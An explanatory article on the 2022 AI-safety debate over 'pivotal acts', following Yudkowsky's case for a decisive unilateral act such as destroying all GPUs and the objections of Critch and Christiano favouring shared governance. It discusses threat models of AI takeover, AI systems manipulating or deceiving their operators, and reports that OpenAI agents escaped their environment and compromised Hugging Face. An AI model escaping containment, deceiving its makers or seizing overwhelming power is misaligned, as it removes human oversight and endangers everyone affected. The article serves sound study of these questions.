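# The rejection of pivotal acts and the turn to governance for preventing dangerous AI

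## What a pivotal act is and why it was debated in 2022

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single decisive action that greatly improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. In the standard example, one AI developer uses its own system to stop every other developer from building one that could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, described the term in 2015, but few people outside his circle used it before late 2021. During 2022, several researchers who shared many of his fears argued publicly that planning such an act was a mistake, and that responsibility for stopping dangerous AI should be shared among many companies, institutions and governments.

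### One safe AI does not make the others safe

The debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work and can pursue goals with little supervision. Writers in the debate reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond any human. Alignment is the work of getting an AGI to do what its developers intend, and a misaligned AI pursues aims they did not intend. Alignment is difficult because developers shape these systems by training and correction, without writing out the behaviour they want. If they correct a system each time it misbehaves, it may learn to be harmless, or it may learn to misbehave only where nobody can stop it. Developers may not be able to tell from tests of its behaviour which it has learned.

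Yudkowsky set a low bar for what counts as "alignment" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the field was not on course to achieve even that.

Even if one developer does manage it, other developers are still at work, and their systems may not be safe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, therefore separated two problems in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). The alignment problem is how to build AI that performs as intended. He used the term "deployment problem" for the question of how and when a developer should build and use powerful AI if it is unsure how safe its own systems are and how close its rivals have come.

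Critics of pivotal acts accepted this much. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opposed the argument for pivotal acts but agreed with both of its premises: AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He asked for one change to the wording, so that "the world", rather than the first group, lets the other projects continue. That change captures most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, because it makes the world responsible for stopping those projects.

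Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and now ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded, was also pessimistic about the alternative of not building powerful AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called this a difficult policy problem that needs a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed, even when the stakes were unambiguous and the pressure to defect was much smaller.

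One reader of Critch's post questioned the shared premise, suggesting that a safe AI in the lead might protect people without shutting anyone down, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses or by deterring attacks. But the reader acknowledged that safety work takes time and money, so a careful project might lose its lead to a careless one.

### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's definition is broader than the standard example. His entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, applies the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes a large negative difference over the same span. The time scale is meant to exclude nearly everything, since most good deeds, however large, barely change the long-run odds.

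He explained the point with a deck of cards. Someone deals through a deck that holds many ordinary cards and a few aces. The ordinary cards are AI products of limited power, such as chess programs and voice assistants, and the aces are superintelligences, red if things go well and black if they go badly. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card stops the game. On this picture:

- A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal.
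- A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing is hugely significant, though not necessarily good.
- A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable and still not pivotal.
- A card that makes the dealing 1% slower, or takes out one ordinary card, does not matter on this scale.

Yudkowsky gives no figure at which "desirable" becomes "pivotal". Forty separate gains of one percentage point would also raise the share of red aces from 50% to 90%, but the analogy has no term for such a series of small gains. People came to argue about, among other things, whether small gains add up this way.

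His examples of possible pivotal acts follow the same logic. They include raising human intelligence so far that the best enhanced people are in a different class from anyone now alive, and building a limited AI that can prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences. They do not include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. He considers a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies a borderline case. Much of what the critics later proposed is a weaker version of that idea.

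His longest example, which involves no sabotage or weapons, is a limited AI that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day in the outside world would give them about 27 years of working time. The scan alone would not save anybody, because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. The act is pivotal because they would no longer be racing other projects at equal speed, and the best strategy after the scan would be quite different from the best strategy before it.

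### Why the definition was guarded

On Arbital, Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch and should not. He had in mind researchers who might stretch it to cover their own work. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment, which they are sure they can finish. The applicant reasons that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each step is somewhat plausible, but the paper is only one small influence among many, and Yudkowsky wanted a term that could not be stretched to include it.

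The concept also had a technical use in designing limited AIs. An AI that is perfectly safe and changes nothing is trivial to build; his examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard question is which pivotal act a limited AI could perform while still being much safer to build than an AI able to do everything. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, on the reference site AISafety.info, describes the test case that MIRI researchers often used for the level of power required, in which an AI must produce two strawberries identical down to the cell and then stop. An alignment method good enough to get that result without unwanted side effects might be good enough for a pivotal act.

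The first version of the Arbital entry used "pivotal" for disasters as well as rescues, so an AI taking over the universe also counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion in conversation, because a person's answer to how hard pivotal acts are depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts as one. On 16 November 2021, another participant in these discussions rewrote the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that "pivotal act" covered only good outcomes.

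### What people came to mean by it

The guarded definition doesn't require force or a lone actor, but most people in 2022 took the term to include both. In his first post, Critch addressed the view that a team with an aligned AGI should "forcibly (even if nonviolently)" shut down all other AGI projects. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he restricted the term "pivotal act" to actions by a single agent-like entity, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. If several states and companies bring about the same result in separate steps, he called it a pivotal process.

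Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act, burning all the world's GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI), probably helped the narrower meaning spread. In *AGI Ruin* he added that he did not advocate this and used it only to indicate roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take, but the example is easier to remember than the disclaimer. A commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested one of the gentler alternatives, a version of the scanned researchers in which thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers would monitor AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

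Sources differ on whether a pivotal act has to involve AI. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, Yudkowsky meant the term for acts that use powerful AI, so a human attack on a single AI lab would not qualify, though it might in loose usage. The Arbital entry has no such condition and lists enhancing human intelligence, with no AI involved, as a candidate.

Others broadened the term in the way Yudkowsky had feared. Raemon, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that people now applied it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. He thought most of them had picked up the term from context and never read the definition. One commenter partly defended the looser usage, arguing that a delay can be pivotal if there is a plan for using the time, but otherwise only postpones the problem. For example, a six-year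 delay is enough if a second project will secure a good outcome as long as humanity survives another six years.

Another commenter on Raemon's post wanted to drop the term altogether. He argued that it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safe. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not set off the next. Commandos could in principle have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but little of the safety of nuclear power comes from such interventions. He also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

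The reply was that rules of thumb about complex systems don't specify their own exceptions. AGI would be new in history, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence about whether this case needs one. That seems right, but it only removes an objection and gives no positive reason to think that one large act would work better than many smaller ones. Raemon was unsure about the frame and suggested that people who disliked it stop using the term rather than redefine it. He thought one demand behind it was worth keeping: a set of plans should be enough to end the period of danger, and many plans that sound helpful are not, even when combined.

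### How the argument became public

The dispute began when MIRI published its internal arguments online. The idea of a pivotal act was about six years old by then. The main exchanges were as follows.

- **November 2021 to February 2022.** MIRI published *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of edited chat logs in which Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, as well as Christiano and others. The first appeared on 15 November, the day before the change to the Arbital entry. In it Yudkowsky told Ngo that whoever first built AGI would have to perform a pivotal act with it. A later instalment, of 21 February, had pivotal acts in its title.
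- **19 April 2022.** Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, arguing that an AI company does harm merely by harbouring such a plan.
- **5 June 2022.** Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, in which he argued that a pivotal act is necessary and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform one. Raemon's post on the meaning of the term followed two days later.
- **17 June 2022.** Critch replied with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his case for reaching the same end through many institutions.
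- **19 June 2022.** Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* point by point and called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided".
- **August to December 2022.** Karnofsky wrote a series of essays on what a careful developer and an outside monitoring body should do as dangerous AI draws near. It began on 25 August with *AI strategy nearcasting*, and he gave a shorter account for general readers on 22 December in *Racing through a minefield*.

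Critch also wrote when he did because he had heard the argument for shutting down rival projects from dozens of people in and around the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by calculation and supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Some were joking when they said that a lab should melt the world's chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but at least a dozen turned out to be serious when pressed. With advanced AI starting to look real, he thought that even the jokes could frighten people outside the community, who couldn't tell them from serious proposals. As far as he could see, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the view themselves.

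One commenter on Critch's first post thought the biggest crux was how hard it is to persuade institutions to care about extinction. People who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. The commenter concluded that they were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading anyone, and rejected his charge that they were committing a fallacy. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Either would be enough to secure the world if it were unlimited, but any realistic plan has to combine the two, with more of one making up for less of the other. Critch preferred this to the either-or terms of the existing debate. He added that technical ability is more useful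 to those who mean to act alone, and political ability to those who want to keep other people's consent.

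## The case for planning a pivotal act

People who favoured planning a pivotal act expected that soon after one group could build a dangerous AI, several others could too. They thought persuasion and regulation would not stop all of them, so the first group able to stop the rest would have to do it, using its own AI, before the others caught up. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in a text chat in September 2021. As Ngo restated Yudkowsky's view, whoever builds AGI first must align it to some extent, refrain from making it more powerful than their alignment methods can handle, and carry out an act that keeps everyone else from going further. Ngo added that Yudkowsky expected those methods to fall far short. Yudkowsky asked him to specify that this was true on the current course, because he did not regard failure as inevitable.

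### How long the first group would have

Yudkowsky estimated that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI and could choose not to push it to the point of disaster. This best case assumed that people had already resolved many social difficulties. After that period, too many people would have the code and one of them would push it too far. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He gave no calculation for these figures, which are judgements about how fast the technology spreads.

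He expected it to spread because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them, which brings AGI within reach of weaker and weaker groups. If every leading company and state held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He also dismissed plans to build only weak, harmless systems, because a rival lab could still destroy the world six months later.

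Many alignment researchers did not share this picture. According to a commenter on *AGI Ruin*, they expected that no project would get far ahead, that smaller failures would give warning before any AI could destroy the world, and that careful developers would use the time to improve their oversight and spread good practice. On that view, preventing disaster takes many people a long time and doesn't require a single act by the leading project. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is therefore about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous.

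### Why persuasion and arms control seemed inadequate

Ngo offered two milder uses for advanced AI. It could monitor every AGI project so well that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could supply arguments, demonstrations and proofs of the danger that would frighten the main decision-makers into slowing AI development.

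Yudkowsky rejected both monitoring and persuasion. Based on how states have behaved, he thought they would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He also asked what the AI would add, since countries willing to impose such monitoring could start immediately. Persuasion seemed worse to him because an AI that could reliably persuade world leaders would be a superhuman manipulator, and he considered manipulation just about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment. This objection applies better to clever arguments than to demonstrations, which may persuade people by letting them see the danger for themselves and need not involve manipulation.

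In a second conversation, published in February 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky used nuclear weapons to test ideas about what governments can control. Ngo imagined a pessimist in the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their back yard. He admitted he could not have refuted this at the time. Control became easier to plan once people knew details such as how uranium is enriched. Ngo expected the details of AI to reveal similar ways to control it, and he thought limits on computing power already looked promising.

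Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear control had gone surprisingly well, and that a narrow supply chain for chips might help with AI. But he saw three differences:

- A more powerful bomb does not make its owner richer. A more powerful AI might, up to an unknown point at which it becomes catastrophic.
- Bombs depend on uranium, which not every country can mine, and on centrifuges that were hard to build. AI is partly software, which can become far more efficient without any new hardware.
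- Everyone knows what sets off a bomb. Nobody knows in advance which increase in an AI's power will be the fatal one.

Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency over seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that governments holding all the training chips could keep AGI locked up through seven years of such progress, if AGI resembled nuclear weapons in other respects. He was more worried about a new method as important as deep learning, which would force governments to control individual GPUs. Seven years is more than three times the longest period he had allowed the first developers, so even on his own assumptions, controls on chips might gain a good deal of time, although he did not think they could last.

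Others who defended pivotal acts were just as doubtful about governments. Some pointed to the failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought a group acting alone was far more likely to succeed than the major governments acting together. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, moderated the two conversations and named two main points in dispute. One was how easy it would be to end the danger through politics, or with AI that is not itself frightening. The other was whether AI would quickly become dangerous once it acquired deep general abilities. Ngo said he needed to work out some concrete governance plans, which would probably take him a long time.

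### Why there might be no weak pivotal act

An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do serious harm, whatever its aims. A "weak pivotal act" is one that such an AI could perform. To be useful, the act would have to prevent anyone else's AGI from destroying the world a year later, and be something people cannot already do without the AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said that people had looked for such an act without success, and argued that none exists.

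He reasoned that the people building other AGIs do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If humans cannot work out how to overcome them, an AI that can must have abilities that humans lack, and it could use those abilities against its own makers. He compared such a system to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its designers' precautions keep working. The developers also could not practise, because they would not get a thousand failed attempts at an act of that size.

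An obvious response is to give the AI only the skill it needs. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy: any method that makes a system good at driving red cars will also make it good at driving blue ones. You might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but you could hardly keep it from being able to. Ngo and Yudkowsky then looked for tasks that might be exceptions:

- **Proving theorems.** Yudkowsky thought that an AI could perhaps become superhuman at this while remaining fairly shallow. If someone found a pivotal act that consisted only of printing machine-checkable proofs, he would make it the first priority for research. He knew of none.
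- **Alignment research.** Ngo favoured this, because he expected AIs to become very good at understanding the world before they became very good at seeking power. Yudkowsky replied that it would require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he thought more dangerous than difficult engineering.
- **Writing plans for people to carry out.** Yudkowsky joked that he could easily write a harmless program that told Ngo to go and save the world. A plan that would actually work is hard to find, and he located the danger in the search for it, whoever carries it out.

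Soares explained this last point by comparing a good plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target, refocusing when there is fog and changing direction when there are mirrors in the way. People who try to switch the AI off or give it a new goal are also obstacles to the plan, like the fog and mirrors. Developers therefore want an unusual kind of plan, one that overcomes nearly every obstacle but gives way to a few particular ones. Ngo answered that the first AIs above human level might fall well short of this ideal, and that training might make them spend 99% of their effort on the task and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky thought 1% would be enough for a system able to design new technology on that scale to kill its operators.

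The failure to find a weak pivotal act is only modest evidence that none exists, since few people had tried. The argument from opposition is stronger, but it assumes that the AI has to supply nearly all the power. If governments were already willing to shut down dangerous projects, an AI might only have to help find them. Yudkowsky would ask why governments don't begin today. One possible answer is that they will become willing once they have seen more of the danger.

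### Why Yudkowsky chose burning GPUs as his example

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act, destroying all GPUs, was meant to show roughly how powerful such an act would have to be and how politically unacceptable. He told Ngo that no act strong enough to work was acceptable in politics, or perhaps even within effective altruism. He thought the example was a poor plan, because the machines destroying the GPUs would have to work all over the world, in complicated surroundings, and harm nothing else. Getting an AI to do that safely would take more alignment work than other acts would. He said he had a better act in mind, which was also politically unacceptable, but he did not reveal it. He could therefore reassure anyone outraged by the GPU example that he did not intend to carry it out.

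In *AGI Ruin* he called burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of what was necessary. He explained that the example had to be an overestimate, because if it were the smallest act that worked, he would have to recommend it. He also tested alignment proposals by asking how each could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his view, many failed because the system they described either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if it could.

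### Fifty researchers with more time

In Yudkowsky's example of the scanned researchers, fifty people running at 10,000 times normal speed do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. Applied to the lead that he thought the first group might have, the same arithmetic gives:

| Lead over rivals | Years of work for each researcher | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,500 | 125,000 |
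| 1 year | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The middle column matters more than the total. A government could also get 500,000 researcher-years by employing half a million people for a year, but each would have only a year to think. If solving alignment takes a long series of steps, each building on the last, extra staff won't shorten the work much. The scanned researchers would have time to pursue an idea for decades, find that it was wrong, and start again. Even at a hundredth of the proposed speed, a lead of three months would give them 25 years each.

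An ordinary grant for alignment research adds a little to a large body of work that would continue without it, whereas the scan would create the only researchers of their kind. Yudkowsky could therefore count the scan as pivotal even though it coerces nobody. But it would not stop other developers, and if the researchers did find a solution, someone would still have to make sure that careless developers used it. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, suggested in a comment that the fast-running thinkers could monitor other AGI projects. Monitoring would address this problem and is far milder than burning GPUs, but it would reintroduce some coercion.

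People also doubted that the scan could come before AI beyond the human level. Anyone who can run a human mind at high speed has the means to run something at least as capable, so such AI would probably exist already. One commenter suggested that a limited AI could design the necessary computers, but he thought that getting it to do neuroscience well might be harder, and he called the whole scenario rather silly. Another thought that an AI might build a scanning system and improve it on small tissue samples and animals before anyone used it on people, but that it would probably be too late by the time the hardware existed.

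### Acting only if the opportunity arises

In a reply to Critch's first post, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that if a careful group found itself in the unusual situation of being able to build an AI that could stop all other AIs, perhaps it should do so.

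He argued that a group able to build such an AI could infer from this that others were probably close behind, that AI abilities were growing fast, and that existing regulation was too weak, since it had not stopped the group. One commenter objected that a group reasoning well would have reached these conclusions long before it had the AI.

Alexander proposed a norm that good people who come upon such an opportunity should take it. He didn't expect this to speed up a race, because people who want power will act whatever the norm is, and people who care about humanity should be equally happy for another careful group to get there first. He was more worried that a group would act before it was sure of its own AI. As he saw it, the group would have to weigh the risk that its AI is misaligned if it acts now against the risk that someone else builds a misaligned one if it waits. He asked whether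 there was any reason to expect groups to be systematically biased in weighing these risks. The answer matters a great deal because the group would be judging its own work as well as its rivals'.

Bensinger wanted AGI developers to take pivotal acts seriously earlier and make them central to their planning. He expected the first AGI systems to be powerful enough for a pivotal act, though perhaps not safe enough, and thought a plan rushed at the end would be much worse than one people had examined for years. He also objected to treating the subject as shameful. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, he argued, people who refuse to discuss one are giving up on survival in those cases. Another commenter put the chance that such acts were the solution closer to 2–5%, and thought that gentler proposals, rather than pivotal acts, got an unfair hearing on LessWrong.

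Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A cautious policy may be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one. His example was the FDA's restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that faulty tests could do but left people without tests. This is a good argument for studying pivotal acts in public, but a weaker argument that an AI company should have a plan to carry one out, since outside researchers could study them instead.

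### Ending the danger and leaving the rest to humanity

Soares gave the most limited account of what the act was for. In 2022 he wrote that the term "AI safety" misled people into thinking that a harmless but useless AI would count as success. He thought the hard problem was to build an AGI that could safely end the "acute risk period", when somebody could destroy the world with a misaligned AGI, and give humanity time to work out the rest. He did not think it fruitful to demand proof that the system was safe.

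He also advised developers to use AGI only to end the emergency, and to leave lasting choices about the future to humanity as a whole. This partly answers the objection that a few engineers would be deciding everyone's fate. Bensinger compared the developers to a fire brigade, which puts out the fire before asking everyone's opinion. He applied the comparison only to preventing the death of everyone in the near future, not to other urgent work such as curing cancer or ending hunger. Afterwards, he wrote, the developers would need a way to hand back control.

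The comparison is weaker on that last step. A fire brigade already has legal authority when it arrives, and it can leave once the fire is out. A group that has stopped every other AGI project has to keep them stopped, or make sure that someone else does.

### What happens after the hardware is gone

A commenter on Critch's first post pressed this difficulty by asking what a successful team should do after destroying the world's GPUs. He argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy and attack it, and that countries would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. To prevent that, the team's AI would have to be able to defeat every army, and the team would then have to govern the world itself or persuade existing governments to cooperate. An AI that could do all this safely did not seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one, even though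 the appeal of a pivotal act had been that a limited AI would be enough.

One defender conceded that destroying the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested that an AI might do this without military power, by changing opinion through propaganda or by building machines that kept destroying GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. He offered these as examples of other kinds of option, without claiming that they were realistic. The first commenter thought that people would find a way around such machines, and that propaganda on the necessary scale was another way of becoming a world government. Propaganda also conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that manipulating people is among the most dangerous things to ask of an AI.

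The objection also raises a problem for his estimate of the power required. He had called burning all GPUs a mild overestimate, but if people can rebuild them, burning them once would take less power than is needed, because control has to last as long as the danger does. Bensinger accepted that requirement. In his view, a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster, and has to begin a lasting halt to the spread of AGI. He listed three ways to achieve that halt: a worldwide ban enforced with existing technology, early AGI, or some other new technology such as brain emulation. The ban seemed impossible to him, although leading proponents of pivotal acts later supported a treaty.

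Another commenter doubted that a group could act fast enough even once. An AI might design new machines quickly, but people would still have to order parts, build factories and correct mistakes. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year during the chip shortage. A single order could therefore use up the shortest lead Yudkowsky had allowed. The reply was that an advanced AI might design machines that copy themselves from common materials, as living things do. The commenter answered that somebody would still have to build the first one. He acknowledged that a hostile AI would face the same delays, so his objection is also some reason to doubt that the first misaligned AGI would destroy the world within months.

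The debate about how much time a pivotal act would gain continued after 2022. In a later post that LessWrong lists under *Pivotal acts*, Thomas Cederborg argued that shutting down every competing project might not gain much time, because of what he called internal time pressure.

The commenter who raised the rebuilding problem had also asked for an example of a pivotal act that a limited AI could perform. If such acts existed, he argued, at least one should seem like it might work in practice, and he had never heard of one. He allowed that MIRI might have a plan it considered too dangerous to publish, but said that, as an outsider, he also had to consider that it might be deluding itself.

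## The case against an AI company planning one

The dispute over pivotal acts went beyond whether one could work. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argued that a company planning one does harm long before it has the technology to carry it out, and that the usual argument for such a plan contains a flaw.

### The missing step

The argument he had been hearing starts from two premises he shared with its supporters: misaligned AGI could cause human extinction, and if other projects continue, one of them will probably build it. The supporters concluded that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

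Critch rejected the third step. His examples of it were drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) charges, which disable electronics, and nanotechnology aimed at GPUs. This step also assumes that the group has aligned its AGI well enough to believe it can safely give the AGI orders. The group would act on that belief whether or not it was true.

He objected to force in a broad sense, meaning any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, sending out tiny robots to wreck hardware without directly hurting anyone, and spreading a flood of AI-generated media to get competitors shut down by legal means. A company could also just display such powers and then bargain.

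Critch thought the conclusion did not follow, because a company with an AGI does not have to use it on its rivals directly. Before it gets that far, the company will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential, neutral outsiders who had not believed such things possible or worrying, and who can then help bring in regulation. Critch did not want governments to regulate AI without help from the industry. He thought there were many workable ways to do it that did not leave one company to do all the work or make all the judgement calls.

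To reach the third step, the argument needs another premise, that nobody outside the company will act in time. Most defenders of pivotal acts already believed this. Critch therefore showed that the argument is incomplete as usually stated, but not that its conclusion is false. His alternative also needs a premise, that outsiders who see the evidence will act on it. Wentworth doubted this, since frightening demonstrations had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research. More recent events partly support his doubt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the Trump administration still maintained that the United States could not pause because China would not.

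### Harm before anyone acts

Critch argued that an institution planning to shut down every other AGI project by force would have to hire people willing to take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people would find it hard to deal in good faith with neighbouring institutions, which would lose interest in working with them or supporting them. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought the damage would spread to AI safety researchers in general, who can influence how companies build AGI only if the people in charge trust them.

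He expected distrust inside the institution as well. As a team grows, its members no longer all know each other and people move to and from other employers, so a feeling of "us against the world" becomes harder to keep up. When a new employee disagrees with the official view, colleagues may suspect that some people will defect from the plan. In the sequel, Critch added a chief executive's concern that an engineer willing to break into another company for the greater good might also leave with a thumb drive and use the AGI against his own employer, because he has a different idea of the greater good.

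In the discussion of the first post, Wentworth wrote that he sometimes advised people to think of themselves as villains, because people who try to be good tend to imitate fictional heroes, and no fictional hero sacrifices one bystander to save ten. He suspected that most people objected to pivotal acts because such acts sounded like something a villain would do. Critch borrowed the word to argue that a company would be easier to run if it did not have to recruit people who thought of themselves as villains.

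Critch expected that if the team did eventually get hold of a powerful technology, its members would feel that they must finally make a difference, and do it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. The pressure would be greatest when the team most needed time to check whether its AI was safe.

The remaining harms come from how rivals respond if they learn of the plan, for example from former employees. If one company means to shut down all the others, each of them has a reason to build AGI first, both to keep some control over the future and to have its own ideas about safety prevail. Their staff may also fear for their lives, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. Critch thought that racing and fear would make everyone more desperate and more willing to take risks. The plan would then increase the chance that somebody builds the misaligned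 AGI it was meant to prevent.

A company that kept its plan secret to avoid this would still face distrust among its own staff and the temptation to act rashly. If the plan leaked, rivals would probably react worse than if they had already known about it.

Another commenter on the sequel doubted that a company's attitude would make much difference. Once the company had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI whether to act alone, and the AGI would persuade it to follow the better course, even if it had planned otherwise. Rivals could foresee this, so they would pay little attention to the company's original intentions. This reasoning works only if everyone, rivals included, trusts the AGI to be aligned and to give good advice. The harms Critch describes arise in the years before anyone can be sure of that.

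Critch predicted how people would behave, and he gave no examples of a similar plan having these effects. His predictions are plausible, but his posts leave open the historical question of how large the harms would be.

### Who should have the means to shut AI down

Critch separated two ideas, which he labelled A for "alright" and B for "bad". Idea A is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear EMP devices that people can deploy quickly and widely. Humanity might use them against an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or against a country building AGI unsafely. Idea B is that the teams building AGI should be the ones who plan to make these tools.

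He agreed with Idea A because disabling a runaway AI's hardware is a much better way to stop it than explosives or mass brainwashing. He thought this was also the main reason that well-intentioned people arrived at Idea B. Besides the racing and fear that Idea B would cause, he disliked the act itself. Invading other people's property is already dangerous when humans do it, and an AGI that carries out or even designs the operation may also be deceiving its makers.

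The distinction depends on consent. Critch had originally written about supporting "legitimate" global regulation, and a reader complained that the word blurred several claims together. For example, calling a new COVID-19 test "not legitimate" could mean that it doesn't work or that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch called the complaint his favourite piece of feedback and changed the text to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

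Idea A also involves force, since a country whose computers are about to be disabled has presumably not agreed to it. But it changes who decides to use force, and on whose behalf. That matters a good deal, because rivals have less to fear from a weapon under shared control than from one that belongs to a competitor. Somebody would still have to get governments to build the tools and agree on when to use them. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

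### Power enough to rule

Critch was mostly concerned with the plan's effects on other companies. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objected to how the plan's supporters pictured the problem and to how much power they would need.

His first objection was that no single act has to be decisive. He described three ways in which aligned AI could reduce the danger from misaligned AI:

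- It could speed up alignment research.
- It could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous misaligned AI is.
- It could use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already taken most of the easy opportunities to gain money, computing power and influence, a hostile newcomer has less to grow on.

Each of these helps to some degree, and several developers can contribute at once. Christiano thought that looking for one pivotal act led people to unrealistic stories about the future and an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

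The objection depends on Christiano's expectation that AI will improve gradually. Yudkowsky often imagined an AI that could build nanotechnology and decisively overpower humanity. Christiano replied that by the time such a system exists, earlier ones will have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research. He also expected AI to help greatly with alignment by the time it could double the pace of AI research. If he is right, the first aligned systems will have time to do useful work before anyone can build the most dangerous kind, but they may not have that time if abilities jump suddenly.

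Even with enough time, aligned AI might not be able to protect people. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs with the necessary power, and those AGIs may be short of resources. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, and thought that only extreme measures might be feasible, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI. A later post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that if many different people control AGIs, whoever attacks first will probably win, and nobody could punish the attacker afterwards because the contest happens only once. But it also argues that a pivotal act would be "risky or bloody" if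 AI progress is fairly slow.

Christiano's second objection concerned what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning overwhelming hard power. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI company gains such power and then uses it for something limited, such as restricting who can own powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order. States would see this as a threat to their existence, and he thought they would be right. Even if the company had good intentions, promising restraint would hardly help, because states couldn't check the promise until it was too late to resist.

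Christiano accused Yudkowsky of underestimating how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond to the possibility, and how toxic such a plan is. He argued that a person would have to be extremely confident about the details of policy to prefer this route to ordinary political influence, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence. Christiano was not optimistic about governments either. In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would rise to a challenge of this size at about even, and the response to COVID-19 had lowered his estimate. But he still thought the necessary change in policy was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was.

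### Replacing a messy problem with a tidy one

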